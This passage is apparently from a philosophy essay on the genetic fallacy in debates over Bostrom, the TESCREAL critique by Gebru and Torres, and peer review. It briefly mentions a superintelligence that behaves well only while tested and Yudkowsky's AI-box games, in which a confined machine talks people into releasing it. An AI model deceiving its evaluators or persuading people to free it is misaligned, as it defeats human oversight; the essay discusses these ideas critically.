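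Critics can reply that a university may belong to the same network as the technology industry, and in Bostrom's case they have good evidence. His Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford claimed in its closing statement to have helped with the early development of effective altruism, longtermism and AI alignment, the effort to give machines the goals their makers intend. The institute was therefore not an outside judge of these movements.

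The reply is weaker for Oxford as a whole, whose philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring. It also needs some limit, because if jobs in California and at Oxford are both signs of the network, no workplace could show that someone was outside it. People's later arguments are a better test. Müller held an Oxford fellowship named after James Martin and published Bostrom's paper, then became one of his critics. Dreyfus, whose criticism of AI Müller printed in the same issue, taught at Berkeley, which is much closer to Silicon Valley than anywhere Bostrom worked.

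### From origin to worth

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by its source. If a roofer tells you that your roof leaks, his word alone is weak evidence, because he will profit if you believe him. But if he shows you the wet beams in the attic, his motives no longer matter. You would be committing the fallacy if you saw the beams and still denied the leak because a roofer had pointed it out.

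Chiang comes close to this when he moves from the psychology of technologists to doubts about the threat. Scott Alexander, replying on the blog Slate Star Codex in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), compares this to arguing that nobody will ever build a fusion power station because fusion power stations resemble stars. The resemblance is real but has no bearing on whether engineers can build one. Alexander is a prominent member of the Rationalist community, one of the seven groups in TESCREAL, but this does not weaken the comparison.

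Brennan makes a similar mistake about Torres. After answering several of Torres's points, Brennan traces the whole critique to "a complete rejection of technological progress" and says this is why Torres can dismiss the movements out of hand. Torres may well want too little technology, but Gebru and Torres could still be right that nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything. Bostrom also doubted that tests would show whether a superintelligence was safe, though his reason was that it might deliberately behave well while being tested.

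The origin of a claim matters when readers have to take someone's word for it. Bostrom printed the reasoning for his two theses, so readers can check it. In 2003 he also suggested that the last step to superintelligence might take days, but he gave no calculation. On that point readers had only his judgement, and it is fair to ask whether years of conversation with people who expected a sudden change had influenced it.

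Bostrom's evidence that a confined machine could persuade people to release it came from games in which Yudkowsky played the machine. Bostrom cited the source openly, so he was not hiding an interest. But Yudkowsky already believed that such a machine would be dangerous, and he kept the conversations private, so readers could not examine what had persuaded the other players.

Explaining why people want to build AGI requires historical evidence, so Gebru and Torres do not commit the genetic fallacy when they use the history of transhumanism to explain it. Their explanation might still be wrong. A reader would commit the fallacy by concluding that the orthogonality thesis is false because Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society.

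Defending Bostrom's arguments as sound because they were refereed also means judging them by their origin, this time in his favour. Referees' approval is testimony, so its value depends on how well they can tell good arguments from bad ones and how independent they are of each other. Suppose a referee recommends 80% of sound papers and 40% of unsound ones, and a reader initially gives a paper a 50% chance of being sound. One recommendation raises that probability to 67%, and three independent recommendations raise it to 89%. If the three referees come from one circle and always agree, the probability rises only to 67%. If they like the subject so much that they would recommend unsound papers as often as sound ones, it stays at 50%.

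Nobody has published the names or reports of the 2012 paper's three referees, so readers cannot tell which of these cases comes closest.
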